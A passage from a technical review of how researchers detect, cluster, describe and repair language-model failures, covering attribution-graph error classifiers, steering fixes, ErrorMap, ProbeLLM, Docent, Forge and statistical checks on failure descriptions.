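| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| School maths | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
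| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The arithmetic classifier falls to 0.570 on school maths, even though those problems also involve arithmetic. The Boolean classifier falls below 0.5, so it tends to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones. Transfer between Boolean and arithmetic problems works better, perhaps because both involve simplifying expressions with brackets.

The classifier trained on all three sets almost matches the specialist on arithmetic and slightly beats it on school maths, but does much worse on Boolean problems. One classifier can therefore learn the signs of error for all three kinds of problem, but those signs may still differ from one kind to another. A set of decision trees can separate the steps by kind of problem and then apply a different rule to each, much as the circuit for a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding contained both mechanisms.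 Training on two kinds of problem and testing on the third would be a better way to look for a common sign.

Even a change of programming language can make the classifier perform much worse. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B. When they trained and tested on the same language, AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. Across languages it was only 0.53 to 0.62, although the tasks were translations of the same problems. Most of what the Python classifier had learned was evidently specific to Python. The cross-language scores still beat a simple measure of the model's confidence, and He and colleagues argue from this that code errors have universal structural signs.

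When Zhao and colleagues plotted the steps along the two directions in which their graphs varied most, the wrong steps didn't form a separate cluster either, but lay among the right ones. The researchers suggest that many errors are near misses, and that some parts of the plot contain only right steps because the computation there is sound. The second suggestion needs a comparison with chance. Even in school maths, right steps outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1, so if 7% of the steps were labelled wrong at random, some parts of the plot would probably still contain only right steps.

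### Repairing one step and repairing many

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the signs were related to the causes of errors by trying to repair some. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the second 7. The classifier flagged this step, partly because a feature in a late layer was unusually active. The researchers traced this to a feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42, and amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the answer to −41.

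These repairs show that the features can affect the answer, but they reveal little about why steps fail. Silencing a feature that promotes multiplication should make the model less likely to multiply, whatever led it to multiply too early. It would presumably also harm steps where multiplying is correct. Zhao and colleagues describe the repairs as a proof of concept and give no success rate. To find out whether early multiplication has a common cause, they would need to silence the same feature in many such errors and in similar correct steps, then count how many answers improve and how many get worse. *CodeCircuit* reports a similar repair of a binary search bug, with the same limitations.

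Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct questions along with passages retrieved from a collection of documents. They compared the attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three datasets. The graphs for wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections, and more of the influence passed through a single node. A classifier trained on the graphs judged answers more accurately than the model judged its own, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The length of the question and answer also affects a graph's depth and density, so comparing answers of similar length would be a useful check.

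Guo and colleagues then examined 667 questions whose passages mixed relevant and irrelevant information. When the model was wrong, less influence passed between the words of the question in the early layers, and more passed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the passages. They suggest that the model focused on text that resembled the question before it had properly processed the question. To counteract this, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5 in the early layers. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the model's own text.

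Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or 34 more correct answers. They applied the change to every question, so this figure accounts for any answers that got worse and is much better evidence than a single repair. But the net gain equals only about 12% of the original failures, and they tested the change on the same 667 questions in which they had found the pattern. They also compared the result only with the unmodified model. Other changes to attention, such as reducing attention to the passages in every layer, might work just as well.

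### Correct mechanisms that lose out or never engage

A model might fail because other parts of its computation outweigh the correct mechanism, or because it never uses that mechanism. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found evidence of the first problem in bracket errors. They gave seven models unfinished code such as `print(str(str(523`, which needs three closing brackets. The models have a separate token for each number of closing brackets from one to four, so they had to choose the right one. All seven were always correct when the code needed one or two brackets, but the four GPT-2 models always failed when it needed four.

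The researchers measured how much each attention head and MLP neuron directly raised or lowered the scores of the four tokens. In CodeLlama-7B, only seven of the 1,024 heads favoured the right token at least 70% of the time on more than one version of the task. One of them was right almost every time on all four versions, making it more accurate than the full model, which averaged 96%. Most components were unreliable, and many raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. Rai and colleagues propose that errors occur when these faulty components outweigh the sound ones.

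Suppose a model should close four brackets. Its sound components favour four over three by 3 points, but its faulty components favour three over four by 4 points, so it closes only three. Multiplying the sound components' contribution by 1.5 would raise it to 4.5 points, enough to outweigh the faulty components' 4 and correct the answer.

Rai and colleagues did something similar with the most reliable heads, multiplying their outputs by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100%, both on prompts that needed three brackets and on those that needed four. They boosted the same heads however many brackets the prompt needed, so the heads must contain information about the number of brackets. This is strong evidence that a model can fail every time and still contain a mechanism for finding the right answer.

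The evidence that faulty components cause the errors is less direct. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so a successful boost doesn't identify a unique source of the failure. A better test would be to weaken the faulty components and check whether the errors disappear. Boosting also failed for GPT-2 Small on four brackets, even though its heads were about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, for which the method worked. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

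The prompts in each version differed only in a three-digit number, so a head that is reliable on them might not be reliable in ordinary code. On a general coding benchmark, boosting 20 heads hardly affected CodeLlama or Pythia but raised Llama 2's score from 11.6% to 17.1%. Boosting heads selected for arithmetic raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but Llama 3 8B gained only 2 points on addition, and GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

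de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found evidence of the second problem, a mechanism that the model doesn't use. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words, for example "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

Because the models were often wrong on problems written in words, de Varda and colleagues used each model's own answers, rather than the correct ones, to find circuits. They swapped plus and minus in each problem, recorded the model's answers to both versions, and looked for the MLP units that made it favor its answer to the original over its answer to the swapped version. This works even if both answers are wrong, but they had to exclude problems where the model gave the same answer to both versions. They defined the numeric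 circuit as the 1% of units that mattered most for problems written in digits, and measured a problem's "loading" as the total attribution of those units.

| Format | Median accuracy | Circuit overlap with digits | Median correlation of loading with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

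The overlaps are Jaccard similarities. They are low, but two random sets of 1% of the units would have a similarity of only about 0.005. Models with more overlap in English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. The correlation in Italian was weaker and not statistically significant.

The results for individual problems are more useful for explaining failures. The models almost always got the problem wrong when the loading was low, and did better but still often failed when it was high. Low loading is a candidate failure mode, but it leaves many errors unexplained. For Llama-3.1-8B in Spanish, it was also a weaker predictor of errors than the model's uncertainty about its next token. Loading explained 5.3% of the variation in correctness, while uncertainty explained 20.4%.

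Low loading might also be a side effect of difficulty. Half of the problems have three numbers instead of two, and half require a carry. If harder problems load less on the circuit in every format, loading would predict errors without explaining them. Comparing problems of the same kind would help rule this out. De Varda and colleagues confirmed, by patching activations, that the circuit's causal effect on the output predicts whether the answer is correct. To show that failing to engage the circuit causes errors, they would need to make the model engage it on problems it gets wrong.

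The two accounts are compatible and suggest dividing failures by loading. Boosting a component multiplies what it already contributes, so it can't help much if the component contributes almost nothing. Boosting should therefore correct few failures with low loading. It might correct some failures with high loading, if the circuit is producing the right answer and other components are outweighing it. Researchers could test this by boosting reliable components in both groups and comparing how many wrong answers become correct.

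### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

Failures might also differ in when they become detectable. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose two types. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the rest of its reasoning adds little information about whether it will fail. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and signs of failure accumulate until the end. Their method uses only the probabilities of possible next tokens, so it also works for some models whose internals researchers can't examine.

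For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers calculated ten measures of uncertainty, such as the average gap between the two most likely tokens. They did this for the whole chain of thought and for up to six shorter windows, from the first 128 tokens to the first 2,048. A simple classifier then predicted from each window whether the answer was wrong. They scored it by PR-AUC, which is high if the classifier can find most of the wrong answers without flagging many right ones. If the classifier scored higher on an early window than on the full chain of thought, they classified the combination as committed and called the best window the commitment point.

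By this definition, 14 of the 23 combinations were committed and 9 were persistent. For Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, prediction peaked early and then got worse, while for Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths it kept improving until the end. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. An early window was better in all 14 committed combinations, and the full text was better in 6 of the 9 persistent ones. But combinations were classed as committed because an early window was better, so the 14 successes were guaranteed and their p-value of 0.00006 is not evidence for two types of failure.

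Choosing the best window also introduces bias. A combination counted as committed if resampling the data gave a probability above 80% that the early window was better. If each of six independent windows had a 20% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 74% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true figure is lower. The bias still matters because the best early window's average advantage was only 0.013, and the 95% interval included zero in most of the 14 cases. Choosing the window using half of the questions and measuring its advantage on the other half would remove this bias.

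Even a real early peak might not mean that the model had committed to an answer. A more direct test would be to restart the model many times from the commitment point and check whether it keeps reaching the same wrong answer. Many of the measures are also averages, so a long stretch of routine text could dilute an early sign of trouble. Finally, the labels apply to whole datasets, which can contain both types of failure. When Thoria and colleagues divided Gemma's competition maths problems by difficulty, they found different types of failure at different levels.

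A common way to catch errors is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. The distinction implies that this should work badly for committed failures, because the model would repeat the same mistake. Thoria and colleagues tested three models on 198 science questions, with 15 answers to each question. Agreement predicted failures much better than uncertainty within one answer did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42. Adding the uncertainty measures helped the committed model least, by 0.026, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent ones. If agreement misses committed failures, adding these measures should have helped the committed model most. The differences are too uncertain to count strongly against the theory, but they don't support it.

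Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for a more precise turning point, the first token where the model goes wrong and a different token would put it back on track. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and found such a token and a replacement for about 21% of them. An analysis that starts from a single wrong token therefore leaves out most of these failures. The other 79% didn't necessarily go wrong gradually, because the researchers also required the model to clearly prefer the wrong token.

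For the suitable cases, they traced the model's preference for the wrong token back to the prompt, which revealed a likely reason for most failures in coding, following instructions and using tools. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any commas. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. In one, the model calculated 1.0175 to the power of 20 as far as "1.4", then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The graph combined everything at each token and layer into a single node, which was too coarse to show how the model had calculated that digit.

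## Building failure clusters from wrong answers

Wrong answers are easy to collect because benchmarks already record them, and researchers can group them without access to a model's internals. They can compare the questions, the answers, or diagnoses of what went wrong, and this choice largely determines which failures end up in the same cluster.

### One wrong answer, three possible clusters

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maths benchmark in which the task is to find the positive integers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite worked down from 12 and found all three, but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer.

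| What researchers compare | Failures likely to join this one |
|---|---|
| The question | Other equations in whole numbers, including ones where the model made an arithmetic mistake |
| The answer | Other long case-by-case searches, whatever went wrong in them |
| The diagnosis | Other incomplete answers, on any subject |

The diagnosis was "incomplete solution set". Another wrong answer had a similar diagnosis. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient but left out the inactive ones. Grouping by topic would never put this question with the one about cubes.

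Diagnoses come closest to causes, but they are interpretations. Gemini might have failed to copy its results into the last line, or it might have treated one solution as enough because the others only reorder the same numbers. Its search also skipped 9 as the largest number, which can't be ruled out by size because three cubes of 9 add up to 2,187, more than 2,001. The omission didn't affect the answer because 9 gives no solutions, but someone grading the reasoning could fairly call it the main flaw. Each interpretation would put the answer in a different cluster.

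### From image slices to text

Much of the early work on finding such groups automatically was on image classifiers. An error slice is a subset of the data on which a model does unusually badly, such as photographs of boats at night. According to *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), early methods for finding these slices clustered the errors first and then named the clusters. Domino (2022) clustered errors in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images and texts with similar content. Domino then built a description of each cluster from a prepared collection of phrases.

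An image's vector mixes its subject, background, lighting and much else, so the images in a cluster may not share any one property that explains the errors. Methods of this kind have produced incoherent descriptions like "a photo of skiing at sandal".

Newer methods describe the images before grouping them. HiBug2 uses a multimodal model to label every image with attributes such as pose or lighting, then calculates the classifier's accuracy for combinations of attributes. Adding an attribute can't make a group larger, so once a combination covers fewer than 10 images, the search can skip all more specific versions of it. Every group then has a readable description, but searching so many combinations will turn up some groups with high error rates by chance. If a classifier gets 10% of images wrong at random, a group of 10 images has a 1.3% chance of containing at least four errors, so about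 130 out of 10,000 such groups would have that many. Researchers therefore need to check a group's error rate on new images before trying to explain it.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, propose asking a person which errors belong together. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it treats colder places as more northerly. The method might then suggest a second error, GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. An annotator confirms that the two errors are alike, a classifier learns from the answer, and the process repeats. To reduce the annotator's work, the most successful versions select the cases about which the classifier is least certain.

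Zhang and colleagues tested this on a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a comment belonged to a slice. For a slice called "disagree", which is based on reactions to the comments, their best classifier was 85.8% accurate when trained on 250 of 12,504 labels, or 2%. With a simpler classifier, slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them have more words in common. Results for "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

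All these slices were existing categories in the dataset, and their labels apparently replaced a live annotator. The experiment therefore measured how little labeling a classifier needs to learn a known group, which is easier than discovering a new kind of failure. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without the size of the slice. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

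### Diagnosing errors and sorting the diagnoses

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a language model as the annotator. Their method, ErrorMap, works like this:

1. For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks whether the wrong answer contains each item.
2. It identifies the first major error that led to the wrong answer, then writes a summary and a short label.
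3. It reads a batch of labels and proposes categories, which it revises as it reads more batches.
4. It assigns each label to a category.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 within each category to create subcategories.

The correct responses from other models help when the reference gives only a final result, although they could make an unusual but valid approach look like a mistake.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets to produce ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 main error categories. The datasets cover maths, medicine, coding, tables, following instructions and using software tools. The team sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total, and used gpt-oss-120b as the analyst model. The whole process took about three hours.

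The most common category was a missing required element, as in the questions about cubes and Tasmar. It accounted for 15.6% of the errors and appeared in 82 of the 83 models. Misinterpreting the task came next, at 11.5%, followed by logical errors at 9.1%. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Instruction-following tests, for example, give models many chances to leave something out.

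The categories also describe what is wrong with an answer more than why it is wrong. For example, "Missing required element" doesn't specify when a model is likely to omit something. To describe a failure mode, the category would have to include a condition such as "the question has several solutions that differ only in their order".

### How many errors are reasoning errors?

ErrorAtlas's most striking result concerns MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three benchmarks that are difficult partly because they require reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on them were not mainly reasoning errors. They don't list the categories behind this figure, but it matches the right-hand side of this table, which is based on their counts for 2,744 errors:

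| Reasoning | Share | Not mainly reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 35% | Computation error | 22% |
| Incorrect identification | 12% | Missing required element | 8% |
| Misinterpreting the task | 6% | Counting error | 5% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 3% | Choosing the wrong option | 4% |
| | | Factual error | 3% |
| | | Other | 2% |

Half of the 44% are computation errors, a category whose definition includes faulty derivations. If these count as reasoning, the share falls to 22%.

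One of the paper's examples shows how blurred this boundary is. A model had to count the regions created by nine planes and answered 166 instead of 48. According to the diagnosis, it used a formula for planes in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and there are no other special alignments, but these planes didn't meet that condition. ErrorMap classed this as a computation error, but making an unjustified assumption is a failure of reasoning. The diagnosis is also doubtful, because the formula gives 130 regions for nine planes, so misapplying it can't fully explain the answer of 166.

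The result still supports the weaker conclusion that a low score on a reasoning benchmark can have many causes. But the 44% figure depends as much on how people define reasoning as on the models.

### Checking the categories

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their categories covered 95.2% of the failures. This is a weak test because the categories came from those same failures, and broad enough categories would cover any failure.

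They also had a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, choose between an error's assigned category and another one picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, but most random alternatives are easy to rule out, since nobody would call Gemini's answer about cubes a unit conversion error. Suppose that every error fits three of the 17 categories equally well, and the analyst model picks one of the three arbitrarily. The random alternative comes from the other 16, of which 14 clearly don't fit and two fit just as well. If the judge guesses in those two cases, it will choose the assigned category this often:

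14/16 + (2/16 × 1/2) = 94%

We might therefore see a score of 92% even if the assignments were mostly arbitrary choices among plausible categories. Asking the judge to choose from all 17 categories would be a much better test.

In a more informative test, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the diagnosis with reworded instructions for the analyst and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. In 75 cases, the new label described the same problem in more or less detail, but in the other 25 it described a different error. Some answers contain several errors, so both labels could be reasonable, but the cluster that such an answer joins still depends on the wording of the instructions.

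Rebuilding the whole list also changed it. When the list was rebuilt with a larger sample and new instructions, 88% of the original categories had a counterpart in the new list, compared with 52% when it was rebuilt with a smaller model and half the original sample. Some of these matches were loose, such as "unit conversion error" with "incorrect data handling", and "counting/enumeration error" with "statistical or probability miscalculation".

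ErrorMap has some outside support, since its distribution of error categories was similar to the one MMLU-Pro reported after a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors. But two methods can agree on how common each category is while disagreeing about which errors belong to it, so agreement on the labels for individual answers would be stronger evidence.

Failures in predicting a program's output can be diagnosed more reliably, because running the code reveals the correct value at every step. For *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 Python programs on 12 inputs each. Three of the researchers independently labelled every failure, three more reviewed the labels, and together they sorted the failures into nine categories. On valid inputs, about 47% of the failures were computation errors, such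 as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9.

Their other categories include skipping a statement, misreading the input, and misreporting a correct result. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the right string of letters but swapped the last two when writing it out. This resembles Gemini's answer about cubes, but here the researchers could establish that the earlier steps were correct.

### Searching for new failures

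ErrorMap sorts failures from an existing benchmark, so it can't find weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't test. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to look for those weaknesses. It starts with questions the tested model got wrong and extends them in two ways. A "macro" search writes questions on topics not yet covered, and a "micro" search writes variations on an existing question. The model that writes the questions, usually GPT-5.2, can run code and search the web to check the reference answers.

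The search has to divide its effort between questions that have already led to many failures and ones it has barely explored. It gives each question a priority:

priority = failure rate + β × √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to question)

A question's failure rate is the share of new questions generated from it that the model got wrong, and β controls how much the search favours unexplored questions. Suppose the parent has 12 visits and β is 1. Question A has led to 6 failures in 10 visits, so its priority is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Question B has led to 1 failure in 2 visits, so its priority is 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The search continues from B even though its failure rate is lower.

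ProbeLLM first has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. It then embeds each question together with its description and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. Huang and colleagues include the description because embedding questions alone tends to group them by topic. To name a larger cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures, some failures at the cluster's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help show which similar questions the problem doesn't affect.

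Topics still strongly influence the clusters because the question remains part of the embedding. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters is about hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how the model fails, but this cluster shows only what the questions were about.

The same problem affects their evidence that ProbeLLM finds new kinds of failure. They clustered its failures together with an equal number from existing benchmarks and found that few clusters contained both. But questions written by GPT-5.2 may differ in style from benchmark questions, so the two sets could form separate clusters even if the model failed in the same way on both. Rewriting both sets in the same style before clustering would help rule this out.

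### Diversity or volume?

Across 12 models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.86 with the average error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways. But every model received 500 new questions, so a higher error rate also means more failures to cluster. They report enough detail on four models to compare the two explanations:

| Model | Average error rate | Failures in 500 questions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
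|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had almost twice as many clusters as DeepSeek, but it also had almost twice as many failures. Clusters averaged 11 to 14 members for all four models. If Llama just failed more often in the same few ways, we would expect larger clusters instead of more of them, so its failures may be more diverse. But HDBSCAN finds dense groups, so extra points alone can create more clusters by splitting a loose group into several dense ones or lifting a sparse region above the minimum size. The correlation between failures and clusters is therefore weak evidence of diversity. Clustering a random sample of 200 failures from each model would separate the effect of diversity from that of volume.

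The clusters also leave out 32% to 51% of the failures of each of the five models with published figures. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of HDBSCAN settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination. On average, such a pair shared a cluster in 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at the lower end, a pair was separated in 45% of the combinations on average.

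Wrong reference answers can also make correct answers count as failures, which is a particular concern for strong models. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers they checked to be correct, so about 6% may be wrong. GPT-5.2's average error rate was 29%, so if 6% of its questions had wrong reference answers, those questions could account for up to a fifth of its apparent failures.

### Transcripts and deployment logs

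AI agents use tools to work through long tasks, and their transcripts are much longer than a benchmark answer. A single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Anthropic's Clio and Transluce's Docent both summarise large sets of transcripts. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Docent as a way to find broken tasks, faults in the software around an agent, and unexpected behaviour.

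In 2026, one common way to use Docent resembles ErrorMap. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of an agent that tries to open files that don't exist. A model reads each transcript separately, notes whether this happened and explains why. A later step groups the explanations by root cause. Users can also have an AI agent run the analysis. Transluce's *Docent Agent* suggests asking this agent to keep dividing clusters until it finds something common and specific enough to act on.

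That is a practical goal, but a search that continues until it finds something useful will probably end with a finding that looks useful, whether or not it is. This is the same risk as with slices of 10 images. Researchers could test the finding by setting aside some transcripts at the start and counting how often the behaviour appears in them. Transluce's tools could help by turning a vague behaviour such as "cheating" into detailed rules that a judge model can apply to every transcript. Also applying the rules to successful runs would give a base rate.

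Docent's approach to comparing two versions of a model is more rigorous because it controls for task difficulty. The user finds tasks on which the new version does worse, compares its failed runs with the old version's successful runs on the same tasks, and checks whether avoiding the failure made a difference. Transluce used it to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents.

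Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain robot failures in deployment videos, based on selected frames around each failure. A second model grouped the explanations several times, with differently worded instructions, and merged the results into one set of failure modes. On videos of robots doing kitchen tasks, the merged set covered all eight failure modes experts had defined, while a single grouping covered 90% of them on average.

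According to a judge model, only 76% of the explanations for simulated robots and 57% of those for real robots agreed with the experts' explanations. A set of categories can look complete even when many of the explanations behind it are wrong, because a few correct explanations are enough to suggest a category. Each wrong explanation can still put a failure in the wrong category. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct set of categories, and that other ways of clustering might reveal different patterns in the same logs.

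### Using clusters for repair

Developers may not need the one correct grouping of failures if a reasonable one helps them fix the model. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) present Forge, a system that uses failure modes to improve a model's prompt. Forge tries changes to the prompt and keeps those that work better on a sample of training tasks. Meanwhile, a language model assigns each failure to an existing failure mode or creates a new one. When progress stalls, Forge generates new training tasks based on these failure modes.

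In one case, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five but missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. Later, it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, but it accepted only two out of ten, again because it had not looked at all the results. Forge put both failures under "incomplete paginated search". The tasks have little in common on the surface, but from this description a reader can tell that the agent is likely to miss something in new tasks where the results take up more than one page.

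Forge then writes four kinds of task around a failure mode. One failure involved a question whose expected answer was "Michael Andrew Fox", where the model had answered "Michael J. Fox". The new tasks were:

- **Positive:** a question about another actor that also requires a full legal name.
- **Negative:** a question about an actress that asks for her professional name.
- **Boundary:** the original question, changed to ask for the actor's professional name.
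- **Stress:** a question that requires a musician's full name and includes articles about other people with similar names.

Training only on positive examples could teach the model to always give full names, which would replace one error with another. The negative and boundary tasks guard against this. A separate model checks that each new task is valid and matches the failure mode.

Yuan and Qian added the parts of the system one at a time and measured the average score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight benchmarks:

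| System | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.66 | |
| With prompt search | 64.17 | +8.51 |
| With new tasks based on random training examples | 62.38 | −1.79 |
| With failure modes | 68.24 | +5.86 |
| With the four kinds of task | 72.18 | +3.94 |

Adding more training tasks didn't help on its own, so the failure modes seem to have made the new tasks more useful. The new tasks also improved the results of three other prompt optimisers, and of a method that trains the model's weights, by 2 to 9 points on all three benchmarks where Yuan and Qian tried them.

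It is less clear that grouping the failures caused the gain of 5.86 points. The comparison system based its tasks on random training examples rather than failures, so the gain could come from focusing on failures, from grouping them, or from both. Generating tasks from individual failures would separate the two effects. Grouping the failures at random would be another good control, because the task writer would still see several failures at a time, but without a shared cause.

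Gupta and colleagues' repair of an indoor robot has a similar gap. Its failure modes included thin objects and featureless walls, so they collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with such features. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when they collected the same number of samples from all over the environment. This is good evidence for targeting, but it doesn't show that they needed to identify failure modes, because collecting data wherever the robot had crashed might have worked just as well.

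Abdollahi and colleagues matched the repair to the type of error. They gave models tools for problems on which the models had made computation errors, and this corrected 58% of the failures. A second attempt without tools might also have corrected some of them. Even if the tools account for every correction, 42% of the failures remained, so the category probably contains errors with more than one cause.

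## Describing a failure cluster and testing that it is real

The description of a failure cluster is a hypothesis about untested cases. For example, Forge labels one cluster "incomplete paginated search". If an agent fails just as often when all the results fit on one page, that label matches the old failures without explaining them. ErrorMap's judge model couldn't have detected this kind of error, because it only checked whether a category suited the answers already in it.

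### Proposing descriptions and scoring them

Researchers can find candidate descriptions by comparing two sets of texts, such as the questions in a cluster and similar questions that the model answered correctly. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, divided the work between two models:

1. A proposer, based on GPT-3, reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidates, such as "is military-related".
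2. A verifier looks at 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set, and judges which text fits the candidate better.
3. The system ranks the candidates by how often the verifier's choice comes from the right set, and keeps the best five.

A description that applies equally to both sets scores about 50%. The verifier is important because a pattern the proposer finds in only ten texts can easily be a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 datasets with existing human-written descriptions. Without a verifier or extra training, a 13-billion-parameter proposer came close to the human description for 7% of the datasets. Adding both raised this to 61%, and a larger proposer reached 76%.

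A description that scores well on the texts used to choose it will usually do worse on new ones. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore set aside half of the texts for validation. In one case, they compared the errors unique to each of two models trained on different datasets. On the texts used for the search, a language model judged informal language to be 24 percentage points more common in one set of errors than in the other. On the validation texts, crowd workers put the difference at 8 points. The difference shrank for all five findings that the paper discusses in detail, from an average of 25 points to 11. Part of the drop may come from the change of judge rather than the change of texts.

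*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for patterns before describing them. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, then uses a regression to select the few features that best predict an outcome. A language model reads texts that activate each selected feature strongly and weakly, then describes the feature. A separate step checks how well the description matches the feature, as with the explainer and simulator in *ADAG*.

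That check matters because a feature can predict errors while its description does not. Suppose a model's error rate is 40 points higher on questions that activate a feature. Movva and colleagues prove that the gap for questions that fit the description is at least

gap for the feature − (1 − smaller of precision and recall) / (share of texts without the property)

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. The last term is the smaller of two shares, the texts that don't fit the description and the texts that don't activate the feature. If precision and recall are both 0.9 and that smaller share is 0.8, the description must separate the error rates by at least 0.40 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points. If precision and recall are both 0.6, the bound falls below zero and doesn't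 guarantee any separation.

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on clicks on news headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of speakers in the US Congress. On held-out texts, 45 of its 60 descriptions were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. To study failures, researchers would replace clicks with whether the model's answer was wrong. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses similar features to compare several models, and reports that the resulting descriptions are less noisy than those a language model produces when asked to compare the texts directly.

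### Why testing many descriptions produces false finds

Testing many descriptions can produce false positives even on held-out data. If 60 descriptions have nothing to do with a model's errors, about three of them will pass a 5% significance test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used. It divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the descriptions that pass. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most (rank / *m*) × *q*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false positives, and keeps the descriptions up to and including that rank. Suppose ten descriptions have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025 and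 seven values above 0.2. With *q* at 10%, the thresholds for the first three are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so all three pass. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would keep only the first.

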